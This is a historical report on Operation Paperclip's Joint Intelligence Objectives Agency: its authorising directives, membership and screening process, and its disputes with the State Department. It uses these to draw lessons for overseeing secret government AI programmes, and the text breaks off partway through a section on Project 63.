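# Operation Paperclip's Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency as a precedent for overseeing secret government AI programmes

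## What was the JIOA, and why compare it with secret AI programmes?

The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA) was a small American committee of military intelligence officers, with one member from the State Department, that ran the recruitment of German and other foreign scientists after the Second World War. It existed from 1945 to 1962. Its programme was code-named Overcast and then Paperclip, which is now the common name for the whole effort. The programme brought more than 1,500 scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States. Many had belonged to the Nazi Party or its affiliates, and some had taken part in the abuse of concentration camp prisoners.

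The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, set up the JIOA. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, it was a subcommittee of their Joint Intelligence Committee, which supplied intelligence to the chiefs and the State Department. Army, Navy and air intelligence and the State Department each had one representative on the JIOA, and a staff of military intelligence officers worked under them. The agency administered the programme's rules, compiled a dossier on each recruit and kept in touch with British officers who ran a similar project. It also collected, declassified and distributed Allied reports on German science and industry.

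To find recruits, Army intelligence asked its Alsos teams for names, according to the Army historian Lori Stewart's *Operation OVERCAST Created to Recruit German Scientists (19 JUL 1945)*. These teams of soldiers and civilian scientists had been tracking down people and laboratories in Europe since 1943. American officials also used a German register of 15,000 scientists, which German officials had tried to flush down a toilet at Bonn University (Djangi 2025, *How Operation Paperclip brought Nazi scientists to the U.S*). Army interrogators then interviewed thousands of specialists, and more than six hundred received offers of short contracts. The first arrivals landed at a fort in Boston Harbor and stayed in military custody while officers processed and questioned them. They then went to bases such as Fort Bliss in Texas and Wright Field in Ohio. Private industry got access to them later.

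The best-known recruit was Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind Germany's V-2 ballistic missile and a former officer of the SS, the Nazi Party's elite paramilitary force. His team built missiles for the American military, then moved in 1960 to NASA, where it worked on the moon landings. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed V-2 production at an underground factory that used enslaved workers, helped develop the Saturn V moon rocket. The Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine in Texas took several physicians and biologists, and in 1995 its use of them drew the attention of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a federal inquiry into Cold War radiation tests on people. The committee's staff described their findings in a working memorandum, *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), but wanted more research before anyone drew conclusions. In 1951 the school's commandant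 had complained that the group who arrived in 1949 were less competent than the first and needed culling.

Accounts give different totals. The National Archives holds dossiers on more than 1,500 people. The Advisory Committee's staff counted "at least 1,600 scientists and their dependents", including successor projects up to the early 1970s, but it is unclear whether the 1,600 includes the dependents.

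The programme aimed to use German expertise for the United States and to keep it from the Soviet Union. At first, officials gave a narrower reason. Physics Today's *Physicists as reparations* describes a scheme that began in secret in July 1945 with the "asserted aim" of shortening the war in the Pacific. Stewart traces the wish to keep specialists out of Soviet control back to December 1944, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff first conceived the idea. Stewart may be right, but the programme's terms did not yet include this aim. In a top secret telegram from the summer of 1946, the Joint Chiefs told General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, that Washington was considering expanding Paperclip "to provide also for denial", the officials' term for keeping a specialist out of a rival's hands. The expansion would also allow up to 1,000 Germans in the country at one time and let them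 stay longer and bring their families.

The first aim went better than the second. Stewart credits the recruits with saving the armed forces and the defence industry time and money. The historian Brian Crim, whom Djangi interviewed, agrees that von Braun saved the country a few years of missile research but thinks the lasting effect on American science was smaller than people imagine. A CIA official judged the second aim, denial, "almost a complete failure" in *German Scientists* (1950), an internal CIA memorandum. The Soviet Union had already taken a number of outstanding atomic specialists, and the Americans had no firm policy and ran into their own immigration rules. The official cited a scientist named Schintlmeister, who came from the Soviet side into the American zone on a recruiting trip. The Americans could not make him a firm job offer. They considered kidnapping him or compromising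 him in Soviet eyes, but he went back to Russia.

### Chronology

- **April 1945.** The Joint Chiefs issued JCS 1067, the directive for the American occupation of Germany, to General Dwight Eisenhower. The public could read it from 17 October, the release date on the copy in ibiblio's *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945).
- **19 July 1945.** The Joint Chiefs established Overcast. This is Stewart's date; some accounts give 20 July.
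- **Later in 1945.** The Joint Chiefs created the JIOA to run it.
- **3 October 1945.** The Joint Chiefs approved JCS 1067/14, a later paper in the occupation file that bore on German science. The date comes from the notes to *German Scientists and Research Institutions in Allied Occupation Policy* (1982).
- **March 1946.** Overcast became Paperclip, by the dating in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip*. Other accounts put the change in November 1945.
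- **3 September 1946.** President Harry Truman approved the expanded programme, on condition that it take nobody who had been more than a nominal Nazi Party member or an active supporter of Nazism. The Acting Secretary of State's memorandum to Truman has a file number of that date in the State Department's *Developments relating to the United States Zone of Occupation in Germany*.
- **30 September 1947.** Paperclip formally ended. Stewart adds that the government went on considering individual cases and that the JIOA remained involved.
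- **1962.** The Joint Chiefs' role ended and the JIOA disbanded. The National Archives' *Records of the office of the Secretary of Defense* gives 15 October as the day of transfer from the Joint Chiefs to the Secretary of Defense's office. The agency's files there include the papers of a Defense Scientist Immigration Program that run to 1970.

Recruitment had been under way for more than a year when Truman approved a larger version of the programme, and the JIOA continued for fifteen years after the formal programme ended.

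### Terms

A directive is a written order from a higher authority that sets binding policy for subordinates, who work out how to apply it. Congress does not vote on it, and its issuers can keep it secret for as long as they wish. One example is JCS 1067. According to the summary in German History in Documents and Images' *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), its orders included dissolving all Nazi organisations and excluding their members from public life and from higher positions in the economy. Those rules officially stayed in force until the middle of 1947. For two years, the Joint Chiefs were responsible both for this order and for a programme that hired some Nazis.

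An interagency body is a committee whose members come from several departments. Such committees multiplied during the war. HyperWar's *Interallied and Interservice Military Agencies*, an official guide to them, counts about 75 major ones that joined two or more armed services or allied forces. Most of the Joint Chiefs' standing committees had part-time members whose main jobs were elsewhere, and many had a full-time staff. Part-time members depend on the staff to know what is going on, which matters if one department is expected to restrain another.

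Classification is the official marking of information as secret. The American levels are confidential, secret and top secret, in rising order of the harm officials expect from disclosure. To read a classified paper, a person must need it for their work and hold a clearance, which the government grants if it decides after a background check that they can be trusted. In a special access programme, a category that came after the JIOA, even someone with a top secret clearance is told nothing about the programme until its managers admit them.

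In this report, a classified AI programme is one in which a government develops, buys or uses artificial intelligence and keeps the programme's existence, purpose, test results or rules secret. Parts of the programme may be public. For example, an intelligence agency might announce that it has bought an AI system but keep secret how the system performed in tests and what the agency's staff may do with it.

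### The question

The JIOA is worth comparing with secret AI programmes because of how it worked, though recruiting a rocket engineer is very different from buying software. The office that wanted the recruits also kept the files on whether they were fit to admit. Fear of a rival gave it a reason to hurry, and secrecy kept most outsiders from checking. An agency that builds or buys AI in secret can easily end up in the same position, with the people who want the system also holding its test results. Is the JIOA's arrangement a workable model for overseeing secret AI work, or a warning against it?

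One answer is that a small committee of cleared officials is about the best oversight that secret work allows. It can decide quickly, it limits how many people know a secret, and it brings several departments together, so that diplomats hear what soldiers are planning. Events in 1946 lend this some support. On 17 July McNarney recommended moving the most important specialists and their families to the United States, and within seven weeks the expanded programme had gone through three departments and reached the president. That was fast for a government, although the decision was made well above the JIOA. The CIA's memorandum can also be used to support this answer. If the denial effort failed for lack of a firm policy, a committee with more power to settle matters between departments might have done better.

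Secrecy is a weaker point in the committee's favour than it looks. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, the most secret American programme of the day, saw the recruits themselves as a security risk. He did not object to admitting carefully screened physicists to the country if they would settle as citizens, but he wanted no foreign scientists near the project. In November 1946 he warned that if foreign physicists could see or discuss its work, the security of its information "would get out of control".

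The other answer is that such a committee judges its own choices. It picks the candidates, gathers the evidence about them and certifies that they meet the standard, and the people who could object either want the same thing or never see the file. The Advisory Committee's staff found a case that shows how this could happen. In March 1948 the JIOA's director, the Navy captain Bosquet Wev, protested to the State Department about delays in the recruits' immigration and endorsed the view that continuing to treat Nazi affiliations as significant was "beating a dead Nazi horse". In September Wev granted a security certificate to Hubertus Strughold, the wartime head of the German air force's institute of aviation medicine. An American intelligence report of April 1947 had said that, judging by his career under Hitler, Strughold "must be in full accord with Nazism".

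The Strughold case does not prove that the certificate was wrong. The report relied on the weak evidence of his successful career, and colleagues in Germany and America described him as politically indifferent or anti-Nazi. It is troubling, though, that the official who weighed the two accounts had spent that spring arguing that the answer hardly mattered.

Four features of the JIOA bear on the choice between these answers, and a classified AI programme has a counterpart to each.

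The first point of comparison is authority, meaning who gave the committee its powers and in what document. HyperWar's guide records that nobody formally defined the functions of the Joint Chiefs during the war, and that they had no legal recognition until the National Security Act of 1947. So in 1945 the JIOA was a subcommittee of a committee of a body with no basis in statute. For AI, the equivalent is the rule that permits a system's use, together with any waiver, which is an official's written permission to depart from the rule in a particular case.

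The membership of a body like the JIOA determines whether anyone on it has a reason to object. The State Department had one representative on the JIOA and the armed services had three, and the operating staff came entirely from military intelligence. In AI, the closest equivalent to an outside member is an independent evaluator, a body separate from both developer and user that tests a system and reports on it.

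Later investigators have to rely on records. Each recruit's dossier held a security report, the occupation authorities' written assessment of that person's past. Some of these reports were changed after the JIOA had read them, and von Braun's dossier never reached the National Archives. A secret AI system leaves test results and usage logs, and investigators would have the same reason to doubt that these are complete and unaltered if the office that wants the system also keeps them.

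Sources differ on whom the JIOA had to report to. The National Archives places it under the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee. Stewart writes that the Joint Chiefs gave general supervision of the programme to the head of Army intelligence, who delegated it to a branch of that office, while the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, where the three departments settled joint policy, kept the programme under review. The Advisory Committee's staff described the JIOA as reporting to the War Department's director of intelligence. None of these accounts describes it as reporting to Congress.

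## What did JCS 1067/14 and the later directives authorise?

The Joint Chiefs, three departments and the president approved the papers that set up Paperclip's programme for moving scientists to America, without a vote in Congress. Popular accounts often trace Paperclip's authority instead to JCS 1067/14. They usually say the Joint Chiefs sent it to Eisenhower on 26 April 1946, with orders to preserve the records of German military research and to hold scientists for as long as intelligence officers needed them. The date cannot be right, because Eisenhower had left Germany for a post in Washington in November 1945. The order about records comes from a different document, the general directive for the occupation, which the Joint Chiefs issued in the spring of 1945. That directive did not set up any programme for moving scientists to America.

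### Which paper was JCS 1067/14?

The Joint Chiefs gave each subject a file number and added a slash and another number for later papers in the file. File 1067 held their policy for occupied Germany. Its papers could be orders, drafts or more minor documents. JCS 1067/7, for example, contains an extract from a staff discussion of 28 April 1945. The Army commissioned a history, the Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII*, which stayed classified until 1978. According to this history, officials had a draft by 1 September 1944 and made JCS 1067/6 the final occupation directive. JCS 1779 replaced it in 1947.

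JCS 1067/14 came between the two. The notes to *German Scientists and Research Institutions in Allied Occupation Policy* date it 20 September 1945. The Joint Chiefs approved it on 3 October and then sent it out as cable WAR 72620. The notes also give its location in the Army staff's files at the National Archives, but neither a published text nor a historian's summary is easy to find, so its contents remain uncertain.

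The best clue to what JCS 1067/14 covered is its place in the article's notes. It comes straight after a June 1945 paper on German scientific institutions and teaching, and just before a message that the American commander in Europe sent to Washington on 8 October, so it probably dealt with research inside Germany. The timing fits, since according to the Governmental Affairs Institute, officials in Washington and Germany were reconsidering the basic occupation policies in the last three months of 1945 and did not know whether to work within JCS 1067/6 or change it. JCS 1067/14 may also have covered the detention of scientists for questioning, but the footnote is not enough to tell.

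The wrong date may come from a mix-up with Control Council Law No. 25, which regulated German scientific research, but this is only a guess. The four occupying powers issued that law on 29 April 1946, three days after the date in the popular accounts.

### What could the commander do under the occupation directive?

Two copies of the occupation directive circulate with different dates. ibiblio's copy, the version that the government released on 17 October 1945, is dated April 1945. The copy in the US State Department's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) is dated 10 May, and its first sentence rescinds JCS 1067, which must mean an earlier version under the same number. The May copy also lists the kinds of people to arrest. Officials cut that list from the public release to avoid warning people whom the Army had not yet found.

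Paragraph 6(f) required Eisenhower to "preserve from destruction and take under your control" the papers and scientific information of the German government, the Nazi Party, the police, large companies and organisations engaged in military research. Paragraph 29 gave similar protection to industrial plants and patents. Neither paragraph mentioned moving people.

Paragraph 6(c) contained the strict rule on Nazis. The commander had to remove from public office, and from important positions in business, education and the press, every party member who had been more than a nominal participant and every active supporter of Nazism or militarism. The directive included four tests, and a person who met any one of them had to go:

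- holding office or being active at any level of the party, its subordinate organisations or groups that spread militarist doctrine
- authorising or taking part in Nazi crimes or persecution
- openly believing in Nazism or in racial and militaristic creeds
- voluntarily giving the party or its leaders substantial support

The dismissal rule allowed no exceptions for "administrative necessity, convenience or expediency", but it applied only to jobs in Germany. An American laboratory in Ohio could hire a dismissed Nazi without breaking it.

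Under paragraph 31, the Control Council, the four-power body that governed Germany, was to close every laboratory except those needed for public health, and each commander had to do the same in his own zone until the council agreed. War laboratories had to close permanently, but first the commander could "detain such personnel as are of interest to your technological investigations". A laboratory could reopen only after an investigation had shown its work would not add to Germany's war potential. It then had to accept frequent inspections and disclose its results freely, and it could not employ anyone who had held a key position in German war research.

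A senior weapons scientist therefore could not lawfully return to his old work in the American zone. Under paragraph 3(e), however, Germans could leave the country for "specific purposes approved by" the commander. This provision comes closest to an authority to send scientists abroad.

The arrest list in paragraph 8(b) of the May copy covered party officials down to local group leaders, Nazis and Nazi sympathisers in key positions in industry and education, and all members of the SS except the ordinary soldiers of its combat branch, the Waffen-SS. The paragraph also barred giving anyone under arrest special treatment because of wealth or rank. Its last sentence allowed the commander to make "such exceptions as you deem advisable for intelligence or other military reasons".

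That exception was looser than the rest of the paragraph. The commander could exempt someone for intelligence reasons without having to report it, give reasons or consult anyone else. If he thought an arrest was not immediately feasible, he had to send his reasons to Washington through the Joint Chiefs, and he could postpone the arrest only until they replied.

Von Braun's case shows how far these paragraphs reached. As a former SS officer he fell into an arrest category, and as a leader of the V-2 work he came under the ban on key war researchers. Eisenhower could lawfully hold him for technical questioning, exempt him from arrest and let him leave the country. It is hard to know whether anyone formally used the exception for him, since nobody had to write it down. The directive did not cover a contract, pay, custody in America, his family or when he had to go home, so the Army needed another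 document for those.

### Who approved Overcast, and for what purpose?

That paper was in a separate Joint Chiefs file, number 1363. Exploring Real History's *Secret Agenda* (2017), an online copy of Linda Hunt's 1991 book on Paperclip, describes the argument over it. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor of war criminals, had told Truman that the War Department would keep likely defendants in close confinement. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, still worried that the military might bring accused war criminals to America. The Joint Chiefs approved Overcast because of the war against Japan and sent its rules to their commanders in Europe.

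The terms allowed the military to take only a few "chosen, rare minds" to help shorten the war against Japan. They would work for a limited time and then return to Germany. A ban on known or alleged war criminals reflected Patterson's worry. The ban was strict on paper, since an allegation was enough to exclude someone, but it did not cover people who had been active in the Nazi Party and were not suspected of crimes.

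Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945. Three days later the Joint Chiefs had a new paper, JCS 1363/2, on assigning Germans to Overcast and to Backfire, a British project to test-fire V-2s. The first rocket engineers reached the United States in September. If the only purpose was to shorten the war, the authority for Overcast had expired before anyone arrived under it. Some histories quote a longer statement of purpose that also includes helping America's postwar military research. Under that version the authority was still in force but had no natural end, and the Joint Chiefs set no date for deciding whether to continue.

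Officials did not keep the scheme secret for long. By 25 August, five weeks after Overcast began, New Zealand's Manawatu Standard had described it in *Military Research* (1945). According to the American headquarters in Europe, selected scientists would continue their military research in the United States under American experts, without access to secret American projects. Their families would stay in Germany, and the men would go back when they had finished. This matched the terms that the Joint Chiefs had approved, so the public had a fair description of the programme as it then stood, though without the number of scientists.

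### Who approved the larger programme?

The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee had its own file on German scientists, number 257. Its earliest documents date from September 1945, but the first numbered policy paper is dated 31 January 1946, when the first recruits had been in America for about four months. *Numerical Catalog and Alphabetical Index for State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee* (Claussen and Claussen, 1978) lists 37 numbered papers up to November 1947. Some concerned recruits for the aviation industry or for civilian work. Two papers of 24 May 1946 dealt with easing scientists' entry to the United States, one for recruits sponsored by the War and Navy Departments and one for those sponsored by other departments. The word "denial" first appeared in a title on 6 August 1946.

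American forces had orders to prevent the scientists under their control from having any contact, direct or indirect, with the Allied powers other than Britain, but by then this policy was already failing. According to an intelligence summary in the CIA's files, the headquarters in Europe told the War Department that enforcing it was becoming "exceedingly difficult" and that some important scientists had disappeared, presumably to work for the Soviets. The headquarters recommended giving up the policy and moving the key people out instead.

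While the departments considered this, the Joint Chiefs of Staff telegraphed McNarney to keep the "closest feasible surveillance" of the scientists on his own list and on the denial lists that the JIOA had forwarded. They also suggested that he draw up tentative plans in case the programme grew. This was ordinary contingency planning, but the Army was preparing for a larger Paperclip before the president had agreed to one. The JIOA played a modest part in the telegram, supplying lists that went out in the Joint Chiefs' name.

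The committee's staff produced a new policy paper on 1 August, amended it on 21 August and followed it on 24 August with SWNCC 257/22. Truman approved the policy on 3 September, and SWNCC 257/23 recorded his approval three days later. The new terms allowed up to 1,000 scientists in the country at once, and let them stay longer and bring their families. This contradicted two of the three promises that the Army had made to the newspapers a year earlier, that the families would stay behind and that the men would soon go home.

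The ceiling limited the number of scientists present at one time, not the total, and the programme went on to bring in more than 1,500. Even Britain, a close ally, was vague about the limit. A British official paper on History Commons cites unofficial information that the Americans would remove about 1,000 "German experts and families", as if the figure included the families. The paper correctly gives the American purpose as denying these people to "a potentially hostile power".

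The length of the stay and the scientists' legal status were also unsettled. In October the committee had a paper on "interim" exploitation under Paperclip. On 5 November it had another on bringing scientists in by immigration, which it amended in December. Within about two months of Truman approving a programme for people in temporary military custody, officials were working out how to let them settle.

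### What was the exclusion rule?

Truman's condition had two criteria, more than nominal participation in the party and active support for Nazism or militarism, and the wording of both closely follows paragraph 6(c) of the occupation directive. The occupying powers had used a similar phrase in their law on research that April, which ordered the removal of senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis. That law also said that past weapons work was not in itself a reason for dismissal, so it was more lenient towards weapons scientists than the 1945 directive.

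Later writers have described Truman's condition very differently. Schumm, in a popular article for History.com, says Truman forbade recruiting "any Nazi members", which would have excluded most of the candidates. The staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments described the official policy as avoiding "ardent Nazis", a standard that would have excluded rather few. Truman's condition fell between the two, and its effect depended on how officials interpreted "nominal".

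The four tests in the occupation directive would have defined the condition's two phrases. Under those tests, an SS officer had held office in a party organisation and was therefore excluded. Nuremberg.media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021) similarly concludes that the condition made most of the scientists ineligible, including von Braun, Rudolph and Strughold. But its summary of the condition includes the two phrases without the four tests. If the condition itself omitted the tests, each official could apply his own.

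The JIOA's director, Wev, had his own reading. In a memorandum of April 1948, he accepted that the security investigations had found most of the German scientists to be members of the Nazi Party or its affiliates, but he attributed nearly all of these memberships to pressures that affected every German citizen at the time. If he was right, the rule excluded almost nobody. Nuremberg.media's reading and Wev's rest on much the same facts about membership and differ over one adjective. How officials settled that difference in particular cases depended on the security reports, and the problems began with those reports.

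### What did the papers add up to?

These papers became available to outsiders at very different times. The dates for the committee's file come from Claussen and Claussen, whose edition of the committee's papers as a whole required some 700 appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

| Paper | Who approved it | When outsiders could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation directive, spring 1945 | Joint Chiefs | October 1945, without the arrest list |
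| JCS 1067/14, September 1945 | Joint Chiefs | By 1982, in the archives |
| JCS 1363 papers on Overcast, from summer 1945 | Joint Chiefs | Outline in the press by August 1945; four of the papers in full in 1975 |
| SWNCC 257 papers, from January 1946 | State, War and Navy Departments | In full in 1975 |
| The larger programme, August 1946 | The three departments, then Truman | In full in 1975 |

The directive containing the strict rule on Nazis was published within six months, but the full file on the scientists took about thirty years to come out. An American who read the directive in October 1945 would have learned that no active Nazi could be kept in an important job in Germany for convenience. The reader would also have learned that the commander could make exceptions to arrest for intelligence reasons, but could not have found out who received them. By then, von Braun had been in the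 United States for about a month.

The lack of a statute was understandable at first, because governments usually run occupations by military order and nobody in July 1945 would have expected Congress to debate a short-term scheme for questioning enemy engineers. The case for a statute grew stronger as the scheme changed. By the end of 1946 the officials in charge were planning for permanent residents, and Congress had already legislated on immigration. The Joint Chiefs could order a man brought into military custody in Texas, but they needed the State Department's agreement for him to get a visa.

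Each new paper also widened the one before, which made the programme hard to judge as a whole. Overcast was a temporary wartime scheme for a few people. A year later the ceiling was 1,000 and the reason was the Soviet Union. Each step could be defended as an adjustment, and the president approved the largest of them, which counts in the system's favour. But officials never had to justify the whole programme from the beginning, as they would have if the first approval had expired on a fixed date.

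The exceptions to these rules are the part most relevant to AI. Under the occupation directive, the commander could waive the arrest rule without telling anyone, so later investigators have no list of waivers to read. The published summaries of Truman's condition contain no exception for an unusually valuable scientist, and an official who wanted to admit an active Nazi had nobody to ask for one. He could either drop the candidate or find that the candidate had been only a nominal Nazi. A strict rule with no lawful exception gives officials a reason to falsify the file. Requiring a named official to sign each waiver and give reasons at least keeps the file truthful. Anyone who writes rules for a classified AI programme faces the same choice when a system the agency badly wants fails a required test.

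## Who sat on the JIOA, and who could stop it?

Under the policy Truman approved in September 1946, the American commander in Europe applied the rule excluding active Nazis. The clause, which Linda Hunt quotes in the book reproduced by Exploring Real History, barred anyone "found by the Commanding General" to fall under the rule. As Hunt gives it, the clause omits the occupation directive's four tests, so the general and his staff could apply their own. The JIOA and an office of Army intelligence did most of the remaining work, including the lists of candidates and the papers sent to other departments.

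### The committee and its staff

The JIOA's governing committee had one seat for each member of the Joint Intelligence Committee above it. The National Archives lists those members as the heads of Army, Navy and air intelligence and a State Department representative. According to Hunt, the military officers on the JIOA's staff generally took turns as director, for about a year each. The first was an Army colonel, E. W. Gruhn. Wev, the Navy captain who later complained about the "dead Nazi horse", became chairman of the governing committee in early 1946.

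The Army's seat went to the chief of the Exploitation Branch, the office that carried out the programme. In 1946 this was Lieutenant Colonel Monroe Hagood, who helped to supervise his own work. Colonel Donald Putt, who wanted jet aircraft specialists for Wright Field, and Colonel Holger Toftoy, who had von Braun's team at Fort Bliss, also came to some of the weekly meetings that summer. Every member except the State Department's came from a service that wanted recruits.

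The State Department's member was Samuel Klaus, a lawyer who during the war had traced the money that German banks and companies smuggled abroad. He had also helped set up the Berlin Document Center, which held the captured files of Nazi organisations, so he was probably better prepared than anyone else on the committee to find out which of these organisations a candidate had joined.

### From a request to a visa

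Paperclip scientists travelled to the United States before officials considered their visas, unlike ordinary immigrants, who get a visa first. The steps below combine the 1946 policy with what Hunt and others report about its use.

1. A service asked for a specialist, often from a hiring list that the JIOA kept. Werner Osenberg, who had run the scientific section of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, helped to compile it. In July 1946 the American headquarters in Europe complained to the Joint Chiefs that the list included many "former Nazis and mandatory unemployables". One service could drop a candidate, but that did not bind the others. The Navy gave up on Rudolf Hermann, a wind tunnel expert from the V-2 programme, after one of its officers called him untrustworthy and reported investigations into his Nazi activities, which had cleared him. Putt brought Hermann to Wright Field anyway.
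2. The War Department screened the candidate's past, and the commander in Europe decided whether the exclusion rule applied. The commander could stop the case outright.
3. The candidate signed a contract and travelled in military custody without a visa, so no consul had to approve the journey.
4. The contract provided for his return to Germany if he proved unqualified or unacceptable as a permanent resident. Since the military had custody of him, anyone else who wanted him to leave needed its cooperation.
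5. The War Department sent the State and Justice Departments "the best possible information" about him, and they considered a visa. They could object, but by then he had been working in America for some time, and the evidence came from the department that employed him.
6. The JIOA could also support him for citizenship. Knight Institute's *German Scientist Program of the Armed Services Departments* summarises a Justice Department letter that passed one such recommendation to the immigration service. It concerned a scientist named Heinz Eugene Schmitt and included the conclusion that his naturalisation would not harm national security.

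Civilian employers had a parallel recruitment route. According to the conference paper *Setting the Stage for the “Highly Skilled”*, officials justified recruitment for the military by "national security" and for civilian employers by "national interest", and the Commerce Department took part from the beginning. This added another department with an interest in hiring.

The third step mattered most, because it removed the only point at which a civilian official could have refused a man before he was in the country. It also lasted for years. Walter Schreiber, a former general in the German army's medical service who had a part in medical experiments on concentration camp prisoners, left the United States for Argentina in 1952 after a newspaper column exposed him. The State Department then said that he had entered in Air Force custody and that it had never cleared him for a visa. JTA's *State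 Dept Disclaims Responsibility for Entry of Nazi General* reports that the Defense Department had authority to bring in foreign experts outside the normal channels.

### Was the State Department shut out, or did it step aside?

Klaus and Wev quarrelled at their first meeting. At a later one, Wev and Hagood accused Klaus of being uncooperative because he had attended a meeting at the War Department without Wev's permission. An assistant secretary of state had arranged the War Department meeting, and Klaus replied that such an official presumably did not need a Navy captain's clearance.

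The more serious dispute was about information. The JIOA and Hagood's branch refused to give Klaus, or the assistant secretary above him, a list of the Germans already employed. Klaus wrote in June 1946 that the State Department was publicly responsible for a programme over which it had "in actual fact no control and not even any information". He also objected that a Navy plan to bring in scientists for private companies would have taxpayers paying to find new employees for large corporations.

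Klaus had already noted in a memorandum of 21 May 1946 that he suspected the group was meeting without him. His memoranda give only his side, but the Army's own files, which Hunt also used, confirm the separate meetings. Eleven officers, including Hagood, Putt and Toftoy, had been meeting to widen the programme beyond scientists. One of their proposals was to include 558 German prisoners of war already in the United States, but the secretary of war rejected it and ordered the prisoners home. A month later Hagood, Putt and others agreed with intelligence officers in Germany on a plan to bring over SS officers and former senior officials who worked for Army intelligence there. Hagood's report to his superiors left out details that the group thought "controversial" enough to delay a decision. The JIOA held an official meeting later the same day, and nobody told Klaus about the plan.

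The secretary of war could reject the prisoners because he had heard about them. Hagood's group then prevented a second refusal by withholding some information from its superiors.

At the end of July the Army's new director of intelligence, Major General Stephen Chamberlin, asked Eisenhower, by then Army chief of staff, to let him include thirty former Nazi experts on the Soviet Union among the thousand "scientists". On 30 August Dean Acheson, the acting secretary of state, recommended the expanded policy to Truman and assured him that the War Department would exclude "persons with Nazi or militaristic records". The State Department's own member on the committee had no means of checking this. At about that time, five intelligence specialists on the Soviet Union, none of them a scientist, were at Fort Hunt in Virginia under cover of the programme.

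James Schroeder's master's thesis, *Programs of denial* (2019), gives the State Department more of the responsibility than Klaus's memoranda do, which make it look as if the military simply shut the diplomats out. State officials supported military custody at first because it let them control access to German technical knowledge. When Paperclip became an immigration programme in early 1946, they had to apply laws that restricted the entry of fascists, and many did not want to be criticised for ignoring those laws. They insisted on legal procedures, then changed and redefined their own obligations so that the immigration could go ahead. In late 1946 the department let the Joint Chiefs authorise visas. In late 1947 it gave the military and the Justice Department full authority to decide whether a scientist was a security risk. Schroeder describes this as helping the programme while avoiding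 responsibility for it.

The two accounts are largely consistent. In 1946 the officers kept Klaus from learning who the recruits were, and over the next eighteen months his department gave up the powers that would have forced the officers to tell it.

Schroeder finds that the military's own shortages of family housing and money were the strongest barrier to recruitment, although officers accused the State Department of obstruction. Officers had nowhere to put new arrivals until earlier ones left custody, which is why they pressed for immigration papers. Hunt's evidence from the first year supports Schroeder's finding. Hagood had no funds for his half of the work. At Wright Field, one engineer had to set up his laboratory in the corner of a warehouse, with mounts made from empty crates, and another sat idle for months, short of books, pencils and paper. If housing and money were the main problem,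 the State Department's legal caution slowed the programme less than the officers' complaints suggest.

Bernard Geehan, an Army colonel who served on the JIOA from 1953 to 1957, remembered the department as uncooperative, though not on principle. Its "deadpan GS-12 bureaucrat", a middle-ranking civil servant, "asked no questions about morality" and cared only about commas in the paperwork. Geehan was defending the programme decades later and insisted that it had nothing to hide, but his complaint is still useful because it describes reviewers who could delay cases but had lost interest in why they had that power.

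### Who was allowed to know the names?

The FBI was responsible for security inside the United States and kept files that might have shown whether a recruit was dangerous. On 3 December 1947 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion agreeing with FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that the bureau should receive the names of the scientists and their dependents to check against those files. The Knight Institute's *German Specialists and Scientists in the United States Under the Protective Custody* summarises the opinion. The first rocket engineers had landed more than two years earlier, and Hoover should not have needed a legal opinion to learn who they were. At about the same time, the State Department transferred security decisions to the military and the Justice Department, which could not have done this new job properly unless the FBI, its own bureau, had the names.

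Intelligence officials could supply information but had no say. On 29 August 1947 the Central Intelligence Group, which was about to become the CIA, confirmed to Wev that it had no derogatory information about one scientist. The memorandum, now in a released CIA file, also states that the reliability of German scientists was always in doubt but that the security decision was not the writer's to make. Four years later the JIOA's director, Colonel Daniel Ellis, sent the CIA's scientific intelligence office a list of the recruits with their employers and home addresses. He sent it "as a matter of interest" and offered to put the office on the distribution list (Ellis, 1951, *Roster of Specialists Brought to the United States under the Paperclip Program*).

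By 1950 the JIOA was also deciding whether important German scientists could leave Germany for other countries. The Joint Chiefs formally made these decisions, but an Air Force memorandum in the CIA's files describes them as "now rendered by JIOA" after clearance from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The High Commission, the civilian authority that had replaced American military government in Germany, could approve most trips of up to thirty days by itself. The Air Force thought the system was too loose. The Joint Chiefs had cleared the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt to go to India and the nuclear physicist Carl Wirtz to go to Spain, although the JIOA's own lists put both men in a critical category. Wirtz was also in touch with people recruiting for an atomic programme in Argentina.

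The JIOA defended its policy by arguing that nothing could physically stop a scientist from walking into the Soviet zone, and that refusing him a short trip might make him more open to Soviet offers. This was a reasonable argument, and the Air Force, one of the JIOA's own member services, agreed about the border. But it still recommended that the JIOA also require the agreement of the State Department and the CIA. This time, the purpose of bringing in outsiders was to make the committee stricter. In early May 1950 a CIA official dismissed such concerns about scientists working abroad, and proposals to prevent it, as not a "useful effort". He thought only better offers would keep them.

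### The quarrel over Project 63

The most effective objection came in 1951, from Americans working in Germany. Ellis had started Project 63 in November 1950 to move scientists out of the Soviet Union's reach. It offered them $5,000 and a temporary visa to spend six months in the United States looking for work. Hunt's chapter on the 1950s, also reproduced by Exploring Real History, describes how recruiters sent fliers to nearly every German scientist in the American zone, which led some recipients to conclude that Washington expected a Soviet invasion. One recruiter, a former diamond merchant from Los Angeles, visited Nobel Prize winners and handed out his business cards. The State Department's scientific adviser, Joseph Koepfli, repeatedly complained to Washington.

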